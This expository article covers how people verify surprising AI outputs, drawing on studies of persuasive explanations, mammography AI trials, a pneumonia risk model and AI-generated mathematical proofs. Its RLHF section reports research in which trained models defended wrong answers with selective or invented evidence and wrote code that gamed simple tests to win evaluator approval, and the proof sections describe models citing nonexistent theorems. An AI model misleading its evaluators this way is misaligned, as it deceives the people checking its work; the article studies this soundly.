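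Other results suggest that explanations often persuade people whether or not the AI is right. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased people's reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and average accuracy did not improve. Fewer people outperformed the AI when its explanations were persuasive than when they were neutral or absent. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two medical studies with similar findings. Jabbour and colleagues found that visual explanations did not eliminate the harm done by systematically biased AI advice. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they were shown, though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

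Citations give readers something to check, but in the study by Chanda and colleagues, apparent support from a source was weak evidence that CORA's answer was correct. Physicians rated whether each cited source supported the answer. They thought at least one source did in 71% of the cases where only CORA was right and 48% of the cases where only the physician was right, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5.

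The physicians' answers changed far more than that ratio would justify. When CORA was wrong, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where one did. These numbers are small. The ratings also weren't randomised, so physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it in the source.

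### Training on human approval

Developers often train language models on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second program learns to predict the ratings, and the developers adjust the model so that its answers get high predicted ratings. If people approve of convincing errors, this training may produce more of them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and 35 paid evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other, a model wrote a program and ten students had ten minutes to judge it. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. The table shows how often they accepted wrong outputs,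 counting only questions that both versions got wrong.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions | Predicted ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models at the tasks themselves. Afterward, they defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote programs that were harder to read but passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try. With the first kind of reward, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than random guessing.

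The cause of these results is now in doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the training cut the stories to less than a tenth of their usual length. They estimate that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. The program that assigned the rewards was never given the story. A model trained this way can still learn to sound convincing, even though it can't learn to answer correctly.

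They then repeated the training for the second row of the table with the full stories, a newer model and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it had stayed around 50%. When they cut the stories again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from access to the whole story.

This objection is serious but incomplete, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part with human evaluators and retrained the model in only one of the three settings. The programming task had a milder version of the same flaw, since about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. Wen's team replied that limited information was part of the design, because real evaluators cannot check long documents either.

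The evaluators did accept more wrong answers after the training, whatever the reason. But the study is now only weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect when the model can find the right answer and raters can recognise it. It is more relevant to outputs that nobody can check, since the rewards for those also depend on how convincing an argument sounds.

### Assigning blame when results come late

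People might learn which advice to trust by watching what happens after they follow it. This becomes harder when a result arrives late and several AI systems contributed to it. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* by analysing how 26 people played a naval battle game.

Each player commanded five aircraft for up to seven minutes. Every minute, one AI adviser recommended how many to send to defend the player's carrier and another recommended how many to send to attack the enemy's. Players could follow or ignore either adviser, and the game displayed their score at the end. Each person played six games.

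The timing of the defence affected the score most. Players tended to do best when they launched defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to recommend launching several at once as soon as the enemy appeared. After a bad game, however, many players delayed their attack and left their defence unchanged. They did this much less often after a good game.

Parakh and Feigh interpret this as misplaced blame. They inferred the blame from changes in strategy, but a player who holds back the attack may just be saving aircraft for later. No group got immediate feedback on each decision, so the experiment also cannot show that the delay caused the mistake.

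The players also had little useful feedback to learn from. The game displayed every score below zero as zero, which hid the difference between a narrow defeat and a heavy one. The researchers used well-trained advisers in the medium and hard games and poorly trained ones in the easy games, where scores were usually higher. Players who judged the advisers by the score would therefore have tended to trust the worse ones more.

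Even a perfect reasoner can't tell from a single shared result which adviser was at fault. Suppose a defence adviser and an attack adviser each independently give bad advice in 30% of games, and bad advice from either one is enough to lose. A loss raises the probability that each was at fault from 30% to 59% (0.3/0.51). To tell them apart, a player would have to follow one and overrule the other over many games of similar difficulty.

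## Medical AI findings checked against patients' later outcomes

In breast screening, patients' outcomes eventually become known. Women without symptoms have X-rays of both breasts (mammograms), and in most European programmes two radiologists read them independently. If either is suspicious, radiologists discuss the case and decide by consensus whether to recall the woman for more imaging and perhaps a biopsy. The other women wait until the next round, usually two years later. Cancer registries record interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening examination and before the next scheduled one.

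Biopsies can test the AI flags that doctors acted on, but the flags they dismissed can be checked only by following the patients over time, which is slower and less exact.

### Flags that only the AI system raised

In ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Stockholm hospital, a commercial AI program and two radiologists read the mammograms of 54,991 women in 2021 and 2022. In March 2025 Karin Dembrower and colleagues published an analysis of how each kind of flag was handled in the consensus discussions. The table combines figures from two trade articles, AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* and Diagnostic Imaging's *AI-Initiated Recalls After Screening Mammography Demonstrate Higher PPV for Breast Cancer*.

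| Who flagged the examination | Share recalled | Share of recalled women who had cancer |
|---|---|---|
| AI only | 4.6% (86 of 1,886) | 22% (19 of 86) |
| One radiologist only | 14.2% (263 of 1,858) | 3.4% (9 of 263) |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 57.2% (360 of 629) | 2.5% |
| One radiologist and the AI | 38.6% (244 of 632) | 25% |
| Both radiologists and the AI | 82.6% | 34.2% |

A flag from one radiologist was three times as likely to lead to a recall as a flag from the AI alone, but the women recalled because of the AI were more than six times as likely to have cancer as those recalled because of one radiologist. One of the women recalled because of the AI was a 55-year-old whose mammogram neither radiologist had flagged. She had a 9 mm invasive tumour that had already spread to a lymph node.

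Dembrower's team suggests that the radiologists relied less on the AI than on each other, which would mean they rejected some correct flags. But part of the gap could come from how selective the radiologists were. Doctors who recall only the most convincing 5% of flagged women should find cancer in a larger share of the women they recall than doctors who recall 14%.

Choosiness in the discussions doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. Suppose 14.2% of the women whom only the AI had flagged had been recalled after discussion, or 267 women instead of 86. Even if none of the additional 181 had cancer, 7.1% of the 267 would have had it, about twice the 3.4% for a single radiologist. But with only 19 and 9 cancers, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 6% of the time.

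Nobody knows how many cancers there were among the 1,800 women whom only the AI flagged and whom the discussions did not recall, because these women had no biopsy. If none had cancer, all 1,800 rejections were right. If 1% did, the discussions sent 18 women home with cancer. The same uncertainty applies to the 1,595 women whom one radiologist flagged and the discussions did not recall. (Discrepant analysis has a similar blind spot, since it leaves the agreements unchecked.)

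The low recall rate doesn't necessarily mean that radiologists distrusted the AI, either. Dembrower's team points out that the AI may have flagged mammograms whose signs of cancer are less obvious to a radiologist. An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing radiologists the same marked mammograms and telling them, at random, that the marks came from a colleague or from a program.

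The team planned to count the interval cancers later, but does not appear to have published the count yet. In another Swedish trial, MASAI, there were 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women after standard reading by two radiologists. At that rate, about three would be normal among 1,800 women. If 15 or 20 of the women with dismissed AI flags had interval cancers, and the tumours were where the AI had put its marks, that would be strong evidence that the discussions had rejected correct flags.

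Agreement between the two radiologists was a surprisingly weak sign of cancer when the AI had not flagged the examination. More than half of these women were recalled, and only 2.5% of those recalled had cancer. But cancer can still be present when the AI does not flag an examination. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (Hovda, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) tested a different program on old Norwegian mammograms. The 70% of examinations that the program rated least suspicious included 107 of the 5,977 cancers that radiologists had found at screening. In 12 of the 107, both radiologists had recorded at least an intermediate suspicion of cancer.

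Recall can also miss a cancer at first. *Frequency and survival of delayed breast cancer diagnosis* reports that in a Dutch programme, nearly 5% of the cancers in recalled women were confirmed by biopsy more than three months after the recall. If a doctor recalls a woman because of an AI flag and finds nothing, that is good evidence, but not proof, that the flag was wrong.

Recording the doctor's initial judgment also helps. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes a German system that displays certain AI warnings only after the radiologist has judged the examination unsuspicious. Its records therefore show which warnings contradicted the radiologist and which changed the radiologist's mind.

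### Old mammograms of women who later had cancer

Researchers can also look for cancers that AI might have caught by running a program on old mammograms, originally read as negative, from women who later had an interval cancer. A high score may not mean that the program detected the cancer, because the score is for the whole examination and could be due to something harmless in another part of the breast.

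*Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* (Moshina, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) compares an AI program's marks on screening examinations with the sites of 46 interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings, in Bergen, Norway. The program gave 27 of the examinations an intermediate or high score. Its highest-scoring mark overlapped the site of the later cancer in 16 of them and was somewhere else in 11, so 41% of the apparent successes had the top mark in the wrong place. The researchers counted a mark as correct if it matched in at least one of the two X-ray views, and only six of the 16 matched in both.

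Moshina and colleagues note that a mark in the wrong place could still have helped, because doctors might have recalled the woman and found the real tumour while investigating. The result would then have been good even though the reason for the flag was wrong.

Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool*, studied 24,427 examinations at an American institution where radiologists could already see the AI's marks. Eighteen women were diagnosed with cancer within a year of a negative result. The AI had given ten of them an intermediate or elevated score, but had marked the cancer in only three.

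In those three cases, the radiologist had access to the correct mark but did not recall the woman. Ambinder and colleagues therefore warn that studies of old mammograms may overstate the value of AI, because they assume a correct mark would have led to a recall.

These three radiologists were wrong about the women, but their decisions may have been sound given what they knew. All three examinations had an intermediate score, and only about 1% of examinations with that score turned out to involve cancer. The AI gave an intermediate or elevated score to 56% (10 of 18) of the women with interval cancers and to about 38% of the women without cancer. Such a score was therefore weak evidence of an interval cancer, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5.

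In an earlier study by Byng and colleagues, the AI marked the right place in 103 of 113 cases, a much more impressive figure. Hovda and colleagues cite that study because it used the same AI system as theirs. The three studies differ mainly in which cases they count.

| Study | Interval cancers counted | Marked at the cancer | Correctly marked, as a share of all interval cancers studied |
|---|---|---|---|
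| Moshina and colleagues | 27 with an intermediate or high AI score | 16 (59%) | 35% of 46 |
| Ambinder and colleagues | 10 with an intermediate or elevated score, after AI-assisted reading | 3 (30%) | 17% of 18 |
| Byng and colleagues | 113 classed as missed, with a very high score | 103 (91%) | 4.3% of 2,396 |

In all 113 cases, reviewers later judged that the radiologists had missed the cancer, and the score was above a threshold that only 1% of cancer-free examinations exceed. When a tumour is fairly obvious and the score is that high, the tumour usually caused the score, so the mark tends to be on it.

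Selection had the opposite effect in the American study. Radiologists using the AI had already found 187 cancers at screening, and the AI had marked the tumour in 172 of them. The 18 interval cancers were the ones not found at screening, so they were bound to include few with a convincing mark.

These percentages are calculated only from women known to have had cancer, so they don't give the base rate of correct AI flags, which is the share of all flags that were correct. Hovda and colleagues estimated the effect of sending every examination in the AI's top 1% to a consensus discussion. The share of examinations discussed would have risen from 8.8% to 9.2%, or roughly 4,000 more discussions. Of the women in those additional discussions, 96 later had an interval cancer, or about one in 40. The researchers did not know where the AI had placed its marks, so fewer than 96 flags may have pointed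 to the cancer. However, the count leaves out cancers first found at the next screening.

### Deciding what counts as missed

Reviewers judge whether a radiologist made a mistake by comparing the old mammogram with later images and the biopsy report. They call the case a false negative, or missed, if the old mammogram shows an obvious finding at the site of the cancer, and a true negative if it shows nothing there. Two grades of "minimal signs" fall between these, one for subtle findings that might not justify a recall and one for findings too vague to justify it.

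These reviewers know where to look, whereas the original radiologist had to search both breasts of a woman who was very unlikely to have cancer. Laboratory studies of hindsight suggest that this knowledge makes the cancer seem easier to spot than it was. *The epidemiology, radiology and biological characteristics of interval breast cancers* (Houssami and Hunter, 2017) describes a pilot study that found this effect with mammograms. Reviewers who knew they were looking at interval cancers called some of them positive more often than reviewers who saw the same mammograms in their routine work.

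Some studies have limited what reviewers know about the outcome when they judge a mammogram. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) had reviewers examine the screening mammogram before the one taken at diagnosis, but the reviewers still knew that every woman had developed cancer. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) mixed 90 normal mammograms with those of Swiss women who later had interval cancers. Three radiologists read them all without knowing where any cancer was.

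They classed 37 of the 119 interval cancers (31%) as potentially missed. But in 15 of the 37, the screening radiologists had raised a suspicion, and follow-up tests, in some cases including a biopsy, had found no cancer.

The AI in the Swiss study gave a score of at least 50 out of 100 to 51% of the potentially missed cancers and 13% of the other cancers. It gave such scores to 25% of all 119 cancers, about twice the 13% in a reference group without cancer. The program therefore did best on the cancers that radiologists could also see when they looked again.

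*Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* (Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the method of review matters. Five outside radiologists first read 239 old examinations without knowing what had happened to the women. Ninety-one of the women had a cancer detected at the next screening. At least two radiologists scored 39 of these 91 examinations (43%) above "negative".

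At least two radiologists also gave such a score to 43 of the 90 examinations (48%) from women whose next screening was negative, so the scores don't establish that 39 cancers had been visible. Without the normal examinations for comparison, ordinary caution would have looked like an ability to see early cancers. Individual radiologists differed greatly, giving a score above "negative" to between 16 and 52 of the 91.

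The same five then reviewed the cases together, with the biopsy results and later images, and classed 17 of the 91 (19%) as missed. The lower number isn't evidence against hindsight bias, because the two readings used different rules. In the first, even a score of "probably benign" counted. In the second, the group reopened only examinations that at least one of them had already scored above "negative", so they could not find a sign that all five had overlooked before they knew the answer.

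Hindsight does not explain every "missed" label. Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2023), in *Breast cancer missed at screening; hindsight or mistakes?*, compared reviewers' later classifications with the scores that the original radiologists had recorded before anyone knew that the women had cancer. The odds that reviewers would call an interval cancer missed were 3.0 times as high if one of the original radiologists had been suspicious, and 6.3 times as high if both had.

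Sometimes the AI marks the right place, but radiologists can't see why. In *Location of AI risk markers and associated mammographic features in screening mammograms*, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) studied women whose cancer was found at screening and whose examinations two and four years earlier were both in an AI program's top 10% for risk. There were 43 such women for one program and 47 for another.

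On mammograms taken four years before the diagnosis, the programs marked the site of the later cancer in 26 and 27 of these women. Two radiologists who knew where the cancer would appear reviewed those mammograms and found nothing, or nothing specific, in 89% of them.

Nobody can tell whether the AI found these cancers four years early, because nobody took a biopsy at the time. The marks may have been on tumours too small for radiologists to recognise, or on tissue where a tumour had not yet started but was more likely to. Doctors also couldn't have used the marks to pick out these women, because about 93% of examinations in the top 10% were not cancer cases.

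### A randomised trial of AI-supported screening

The MASAI trial did not need such reviews because it compared two complete screening methods. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 Swedish women. Half were randomly assigned to standard reading by two radiologists. For the other half, an AI program decided whether one or two radiologists would read each examination and marked suspicious findings for them.

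The researchers then counted interval cancers for two years in both groups, whether or not anyone had flagged the mammogram. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 per 1,000 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

Before the analysis, the team had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, meaning that AI-supported screening would pass if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than with standard screening. It passed narrowly, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the true effect could be a large improvement, no change or a modest worsening. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* has the headline "Fewer missed cancer cases". The count was lower with AI (82 against 93), but the trial did not establish that the AI caused the difference. If the AI had no effect, a difference at least this large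 would arise by chance about 41% of the time.

The trial is still the best evidence here that this use of AI is safe. Random assignment made the groups comparable, and the main result did not depend on anyone's opinion about what a radiologist should have seen. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do in the AI-supported group, according to Lund University, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

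But the trial tested a combination of the program, the rule for assigning readers, and the radiologists' own decisions. The result could have been the same even if the AI's marks were useless and its sorting only helped radiologists concentrate on the riskiest examinations. The trial also can't show whether the AI saved a particular woman. Two radiologists working without AI might have found the same tumour, and some women in the AI-supported group were recalled because of marks on healthy tissue.

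The result also may not apply to other programs and countries. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, reviewed 26 studies and found that accuracy varied too much between them to predict how AI would perform in a new screening program, and they recommend testing it locally first. They also note that the larger and more precise gains in cancer detection came from studies without random assignment. Other differences between the groups may therefore explain some of those gains.

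### Cancers that would never have caused harm

A biopsy can show that a tumour is cancer, but not how the tumour would have behaved if nobody had found it. Some cancers grow so slowly that the patient would have died of something else without noticing them. Finding such a cancer is called overdiagnosis, and it gives the patient the anxiety and side effects of treatment without any benefit.

When an AI flag leads to an overdiagnosed cancer, the tissue is cancerous, so every study that uses biopsy as its reference standard counts the flag as a success, even though the flag did not help the woman.

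ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports that screening in the MASAI trial found 338 cancers in the AI-supported group and 262 in the other, a difference of 76. Yet the AI-supported group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Including interval cancers, doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI-supported group and 355 in the other.

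Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers to begin with. Chance alone would produce a gap of 65 or more only about 2% of the time. Some of the additional cancers would probably otherwise have been found at the next screening or later, and finding those early may well have helped. Others may have been overdiagnosed. We can't tell from the totals how many of each there were.

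Overdiagnosis can even make a screening method look more sensitive. The trial calculated sensitivity as the share of all diagnosed cancers that screening found:

- with AI support, 338/420 = 80.5%;
- without it, 262/355 = 73.8%.

If screening in the group without AI had found another 76 cancers, all of them harmless, its sensitivity would have risen by 4.6 percentage points to 78.4% (338/431), even though there would still have been 93 interval cancers. There is no reason to think that all 76 were harmless, but this extreme case shows that the rise in sensitivity does not by itself prove a benefit.

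Later screening rounds would help distinguish between these explanations. If AI mostly finds cancers earlier, the next round should find fewer in the women who had AI-supported screening, though the drop should be smaller if many of the additional cancers would otherwise never have been diagnosed. The healthcare publication AJMC notes that MASAI covered only one round.

The pattern in ScreenTrustCAD remained when Dembrower's team counted only invasive cancers, which have begun to spread into surrounding tissue. These were found in 13% of the women recalled after an AI-only flag and 3% of those recalled after a flag from one radiologist. This is somewhat reassuring, because invasive cancers are more likely to be dangerous than those still confined to the milk ducts, but they can be overdiagnosed too.

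### The pneumonia model that rated asthma as a low risk

Doctors treat most of the cancers they find, so they rarely see what would have happened without treatment. In a well-known case from pneumonia research, treatment also distorted what a model learned, even though the model predicted outcomes correctly.

In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a project from the 1990s that used hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This surprised the doctors, since asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

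Patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals knew they were in danger and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. The model had estimated the risk for asthma patients who received this care, but the hospital needed to know the risk if it sent them home.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die, while those with asthma die 5% of the time with intensive care and 20% of the time without it. A model trained on the records would correctly predict a 5% risk for asthma patients and rank them as safer than the rest. A hospital that sent them home on that basis would raise their death rate from 5% to 20%.

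The project's most accurate model was a neural network, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients. They could have corrected the asthma problem, but they couldn't see what similar patterns the network had learned. Caruana and colleagues later trained a model whose rules people could read and edit. It learned the same pattern about asthma, but doctors could find and remove it.

Checking the original prediction against more patients' outcomes would not have revealed the danger. New records from the same hospitals would also have shown that asthma patients rarely died, because those patients would have been treated in intensive care too.

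## Mathematical proofs judged by referees and by proof-checking software

Mathematical proofs suit independent checking better than any other kind of surprising output. Mathematicians can check a proof as soon as it is written. Each step has to follow from the assumptions, earlier steps or results already proved. A reader who has confirmed every step knows that the theorem is true, no matter who wrote the proof or how odd its central idea looks.

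Checking a proof takes a lot of work, though. Reviewing one usually takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. One false step can ruin a long argument, and language models' false steps are often hard to spot. Howlett (2026) reports in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that models cite a known theorem as if it were stronger than it is, or bury a mistake in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, a Stanford mathematician, told Howlett that one is tempted to say, "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!"

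A theorem can be true even if its proof is wrong, so a verdict on whether the theorem is true is separate from a verdict on whether the proof establishes it.

### How the verdicts of February 2026 changed

Abouzaid helps run First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' own research. On 5 February 2026 its 11 organisers published ten lemmas (minor theorems needed for larger ones) that they had proved, but whose proofs they had not released. Anyone could attempt them until the organisers published the official proofs just over a week later.

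The organisers had already tried the lemmas on publicly available models. The models wrote a confident proof of every lemma, but only two proofs were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. A proof nearly identical to one of those two turned out to exist already.

On 14 February, OpenAI posted an unreleased model's attempts at all ten problems. After a week of expert feedback, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six had "a high chance of being correct". Other mathematicians soon pointed to possible holes in at least one. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) withdrew the claim about problem 2, citing the official commentary and outside analysis, which left five that the company thought were likely correct. OpenAI's staff had sometimes suggested which strategies to retry, and for some problems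 they picked the best of several attempts, so the five don't reflect the model's work alone.

Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, a mathematics agent, in FirstProof, and it wrote its proofs without human help. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that they emailed the results to the organisers 52 minutes before the deadline, so the official solutions could not have influenced the results. They ran two versions of the agent, and both offered proofs for the same six problems and nothing for the other four.

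| Problem | Experts on version A | Experts on version B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to five of seven |
| 9 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct |

DeepMind's total of six counts a problem as solved if the better of its two proofs is right, and its researchers used their expertise to choose the better one. Without an expert to choose, a user would have had twelve proofs, nine of them right. All twelve had passed a model's automatic check for errors. The check stopped one proof of a problem outside those six, but it passed version A's flawed proof of problem 7 after a round of repairs. That proof relied on a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes a shape, without establishing the finiteness conditions the rule requires.

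Problem 8 shows how experts can disagree about a proof without disagreeing about the mathematics. Three outside specialists accepted version B's proof before the deadline. A mathematician at the company had reservations, so the team asked more people and ended up with five for and two against. Feng and colleagues found that nobody had identified an error. Everyone essentially agreed about what the proof contained, and most thought that parts of two steps were vague. They differed on whether such a proof was "publishable after minor revisions", the standard that the team had adopted. (A vague step is also a place where an error could be hiding, so the two dissenters may have had more than style in mind.)

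By mid-March, experts thought the two companies' systems had together solved up to eight of the ten problems, at least partially. Daniel Litt, a Toronto mathematician quoted by Howlett, said the models "also produced thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". The organisers had planned no formal grading and found some solutions nearly impossible to vet, according to Harvard FAS's *Inquiry & Impact*.

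### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers ran the AI systems themselves and hired referees. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes ten new problems, each from a different field and with an unpublished human proof of at most eight pages. Four systems had 24 hours and no human help. Server errors stopped one system from answering one problem, leaving 39 submissions.

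Thirty experts, three for each problem, met at Harvard for two days. The organisers replaced the systems' names with random animal names and gave each submission to two or three referees. There were four grades:

- essentially flawless, where any objections are about style;
- minor revisions, for a few errors that are easy to correct;
- major revisions, for a flaw that would take significant work to repair;
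- rejection, for a strategy that nobody could clearly save.

The first two grades counted as a pass. Referees who hesitated between minor and major revisions had to ask whether they would trust a competent mathematician's fix for the gap without checking it. A correct and comprehensible proof could not be graded below minor revisions, however badly written.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
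|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Moonshot Harness (UCLA) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| All four | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 |

Seventeen of the 39 submissions passed (44%), and seven of the ten problems had at least one passing solution. This 44% is not a base rate for AI proofs in general, because the organisers chose problems that several slightly weaker models had failed in a preliminary test, and technical faults corrupted some of Momus's runs. At least five of the rejected submissions included a statement that they were incomplete, and without those, half of the submissions passed.

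Some accounts give ProofCouncil's score as six, while Scientific American gives it as "six or seven", explaining that some answers were close to the line between minor and major revisions. The score also varies because ProofCouncil's answer to one problem was missing. The organisers thought it plausible that ProofCouncil would have solved that problem, because it was built on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, whose own solution was essentially flawless.

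The contributors had written down beforehand how hard they thought their problems were, so we can tell what would have surprised them. Sam Payne and Jidong Wang gave a sufficiently advanced system a 40% to 50% chance of completing the last step of problem 8, but none of the four systems did. Richard Schwartz, who had set a variant of a problem he had solved in a published paper, expected to be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his own. Three systems solved it, all by adapting Schwartz's published argument, and two of them didn't cite the paper. The editors note that a journal would probably have rejected one of these proofs at once for lack of attribution. First Proof still passed all three because the mathematics was correct.

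### Two proofs of the same theorem

The clearest contrast was on problem 5. It concerned an equation for a curve that random noise shakes at every point and that gets an infinitely sharp push wherever its height crosses zero. Over time, such a system may settle into a stable statistical pattern, called an invariant measure. The problem was to prove or disprove that the system has at most one invariant measure. The three mathematicians who contributed the problem had needed four to five weeks to prove that it does.

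ProofCouncil's proof bounded the combined effect of all the pushes using a recent tool, the stochastic sewing lemma. This bound made it possible to compare the equation with a simpler one that has no pushes. The proof then showed that if a set of curves has probability zero under the simpler equation's long-run pattern, it also has probability zero under the full equation, from any starting curve. Uniqueness follows by a classical argument. All three referees rated the proof essentially flawless. Abouzaid and colleagues call it novel, and one of its intermediate results was somewhat stronger than the corresponding one in the human proof.

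ChatGPT 5.5 Pro also submitted what it presented as a complete proof. It correctly showed that an invariant measure exists, which was already known. To prove uniqueness, it needed a similar comparison to hold from every starting curve, and it cited a published theorem for this. The theorem covers only "almost every" starting curve, meaning all except a set that has probability zero under the known invariant measure. A second invariant measure could be concentrated on those exceptions, so the theorem doesn't cover the case that the proof had to rule out. The submission had called this the "key point". All three referees rejected the proof, and the editors remark that a non-expert would have found the error hard to isolate.

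Both submissions reached the right conclusion, so a grader who compared only conclusions with the official answer would have accepted both. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) used a language model to compare its system's results with First Proof's published answers, and rightly says that such grades are not reviews of the proofs.

False citations caused several other rejections. On problem 4, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who contributed the problem, and used it to derive the result in a few lines. The theorem was essentially the statement the model had to prove, and Guth's paper does not contain it. On problem 3, one of the model's unsupported lemmas was close to a conjecture that is still open.

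### How far the referees agreed

The editors' summaries make the referees' recommendations clear for 24 of the 39 submissions. In 22 of these, all the referees who gave a recommendation agreed. In the other two, they differed by one grade, once between essentially flawless and minor revisions and once between major revisions and rejection. No summary describes referees disagreeing about whether a proof should pass.

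The referees agreed remarkably well compared with the physicians and radiologists in the earlier experiments, but they worked in the same place and could ask each other to clarify mathematical points. The sample of 24 submissions is also small. If referees disagreed on pass or fail for 12% of all proofs, a set of 24 would still contain no such disagreement about 5% of the time.

Two or three referees can also agree when a larger group would not. Seven people judged Aletheia's proof of problem 8. Two of them picked at random would both have accepted it 48% of the time, and three would all have accepted it 29% of the time. The first three specialists the company asked all accepted it.

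Agreement among referees also doesn't rule out an error that they all missed. First Proof published the submissions and the reports, so other mathematicians can look for such errors, and software can help them. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, collected 21 proofs of First Proof problems that experts had classed as valid or invalid. A language model that read each proof as a whole caught eight of the ten invalid ones. The two it missed made false claims about unfamiliar mathematics look rigorous. Sun then made the model write out every step in more detail and justify each outside theorem. This version rejected all ten invalid proofs but also failed to verify three of the eleven valid ones.

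In one of those three cases, the proof relied on a convention that specialists take for granted and don't write down. The strictness that keeps a checker from accepting many invalid proofs therefore also makes it reject some valid ones, at least until it accounts for the field's conventions. Ten invalid proofs are also too few to show that the stricter method never accepts a bad one.

### The third batch

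In October 2026 thirty reviewers graded answers to another ten problems, whose human proofs ran to as many as 12 pages. This time they scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. Correctness was scored from −1 to 1, and 0.5 or more counted as correct. A wrong proof could lose points, while declining to answer scored zero. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey, notes that the test therefore takes into account the burden of reading incorrect proofs.

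ProofCouncil, now built on newer models, solved nine problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven without a harness (extra software that has models check and improve the work), and a system called MerLean solved four. Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none, and all its submissions contained major errors. First Proof (2026) reports that every problem had a correct solution from at least one system.

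Anthropic's Siege declined five problems, which left the referees five fewer proofs to check, and solved three of the five it attempted. The proofs it submitted were no more reliable than Astra's (60% correct against 70%), though the difference means little with so few problems.

Correctness had improved faster than citation and exposition. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and about a third of ProofCouncil's received negative scores for exposition. *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the second and third batches, since both the problems and the scoring rules changed. The progress is still hard to dismiss, because the organisers got two correct proofs out of ten from public models in February, and by October a public model alone produced seven on problems with longer human proofs.

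### Erdős problems and the word "open"

The First Proof organisers knew that each of their problems had a solution and had tried to make sure that the solutions weren't public. When problems are supposed to be unsolved, somebody also has to check whether they have already been solved.

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed over a thousand problems in papers and talks, which Thomas Bloom collects on a website. At the end of October 2025, the site listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them as "open". In their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke point out that mathematicians have wasted effort on Erdős problems that had already been solved. They used GPT-5 mainly to search the literature, where it found earlier solutions to some problems and notable partial progress on ten others. They also corrected a misprint in the statement of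 another problem.

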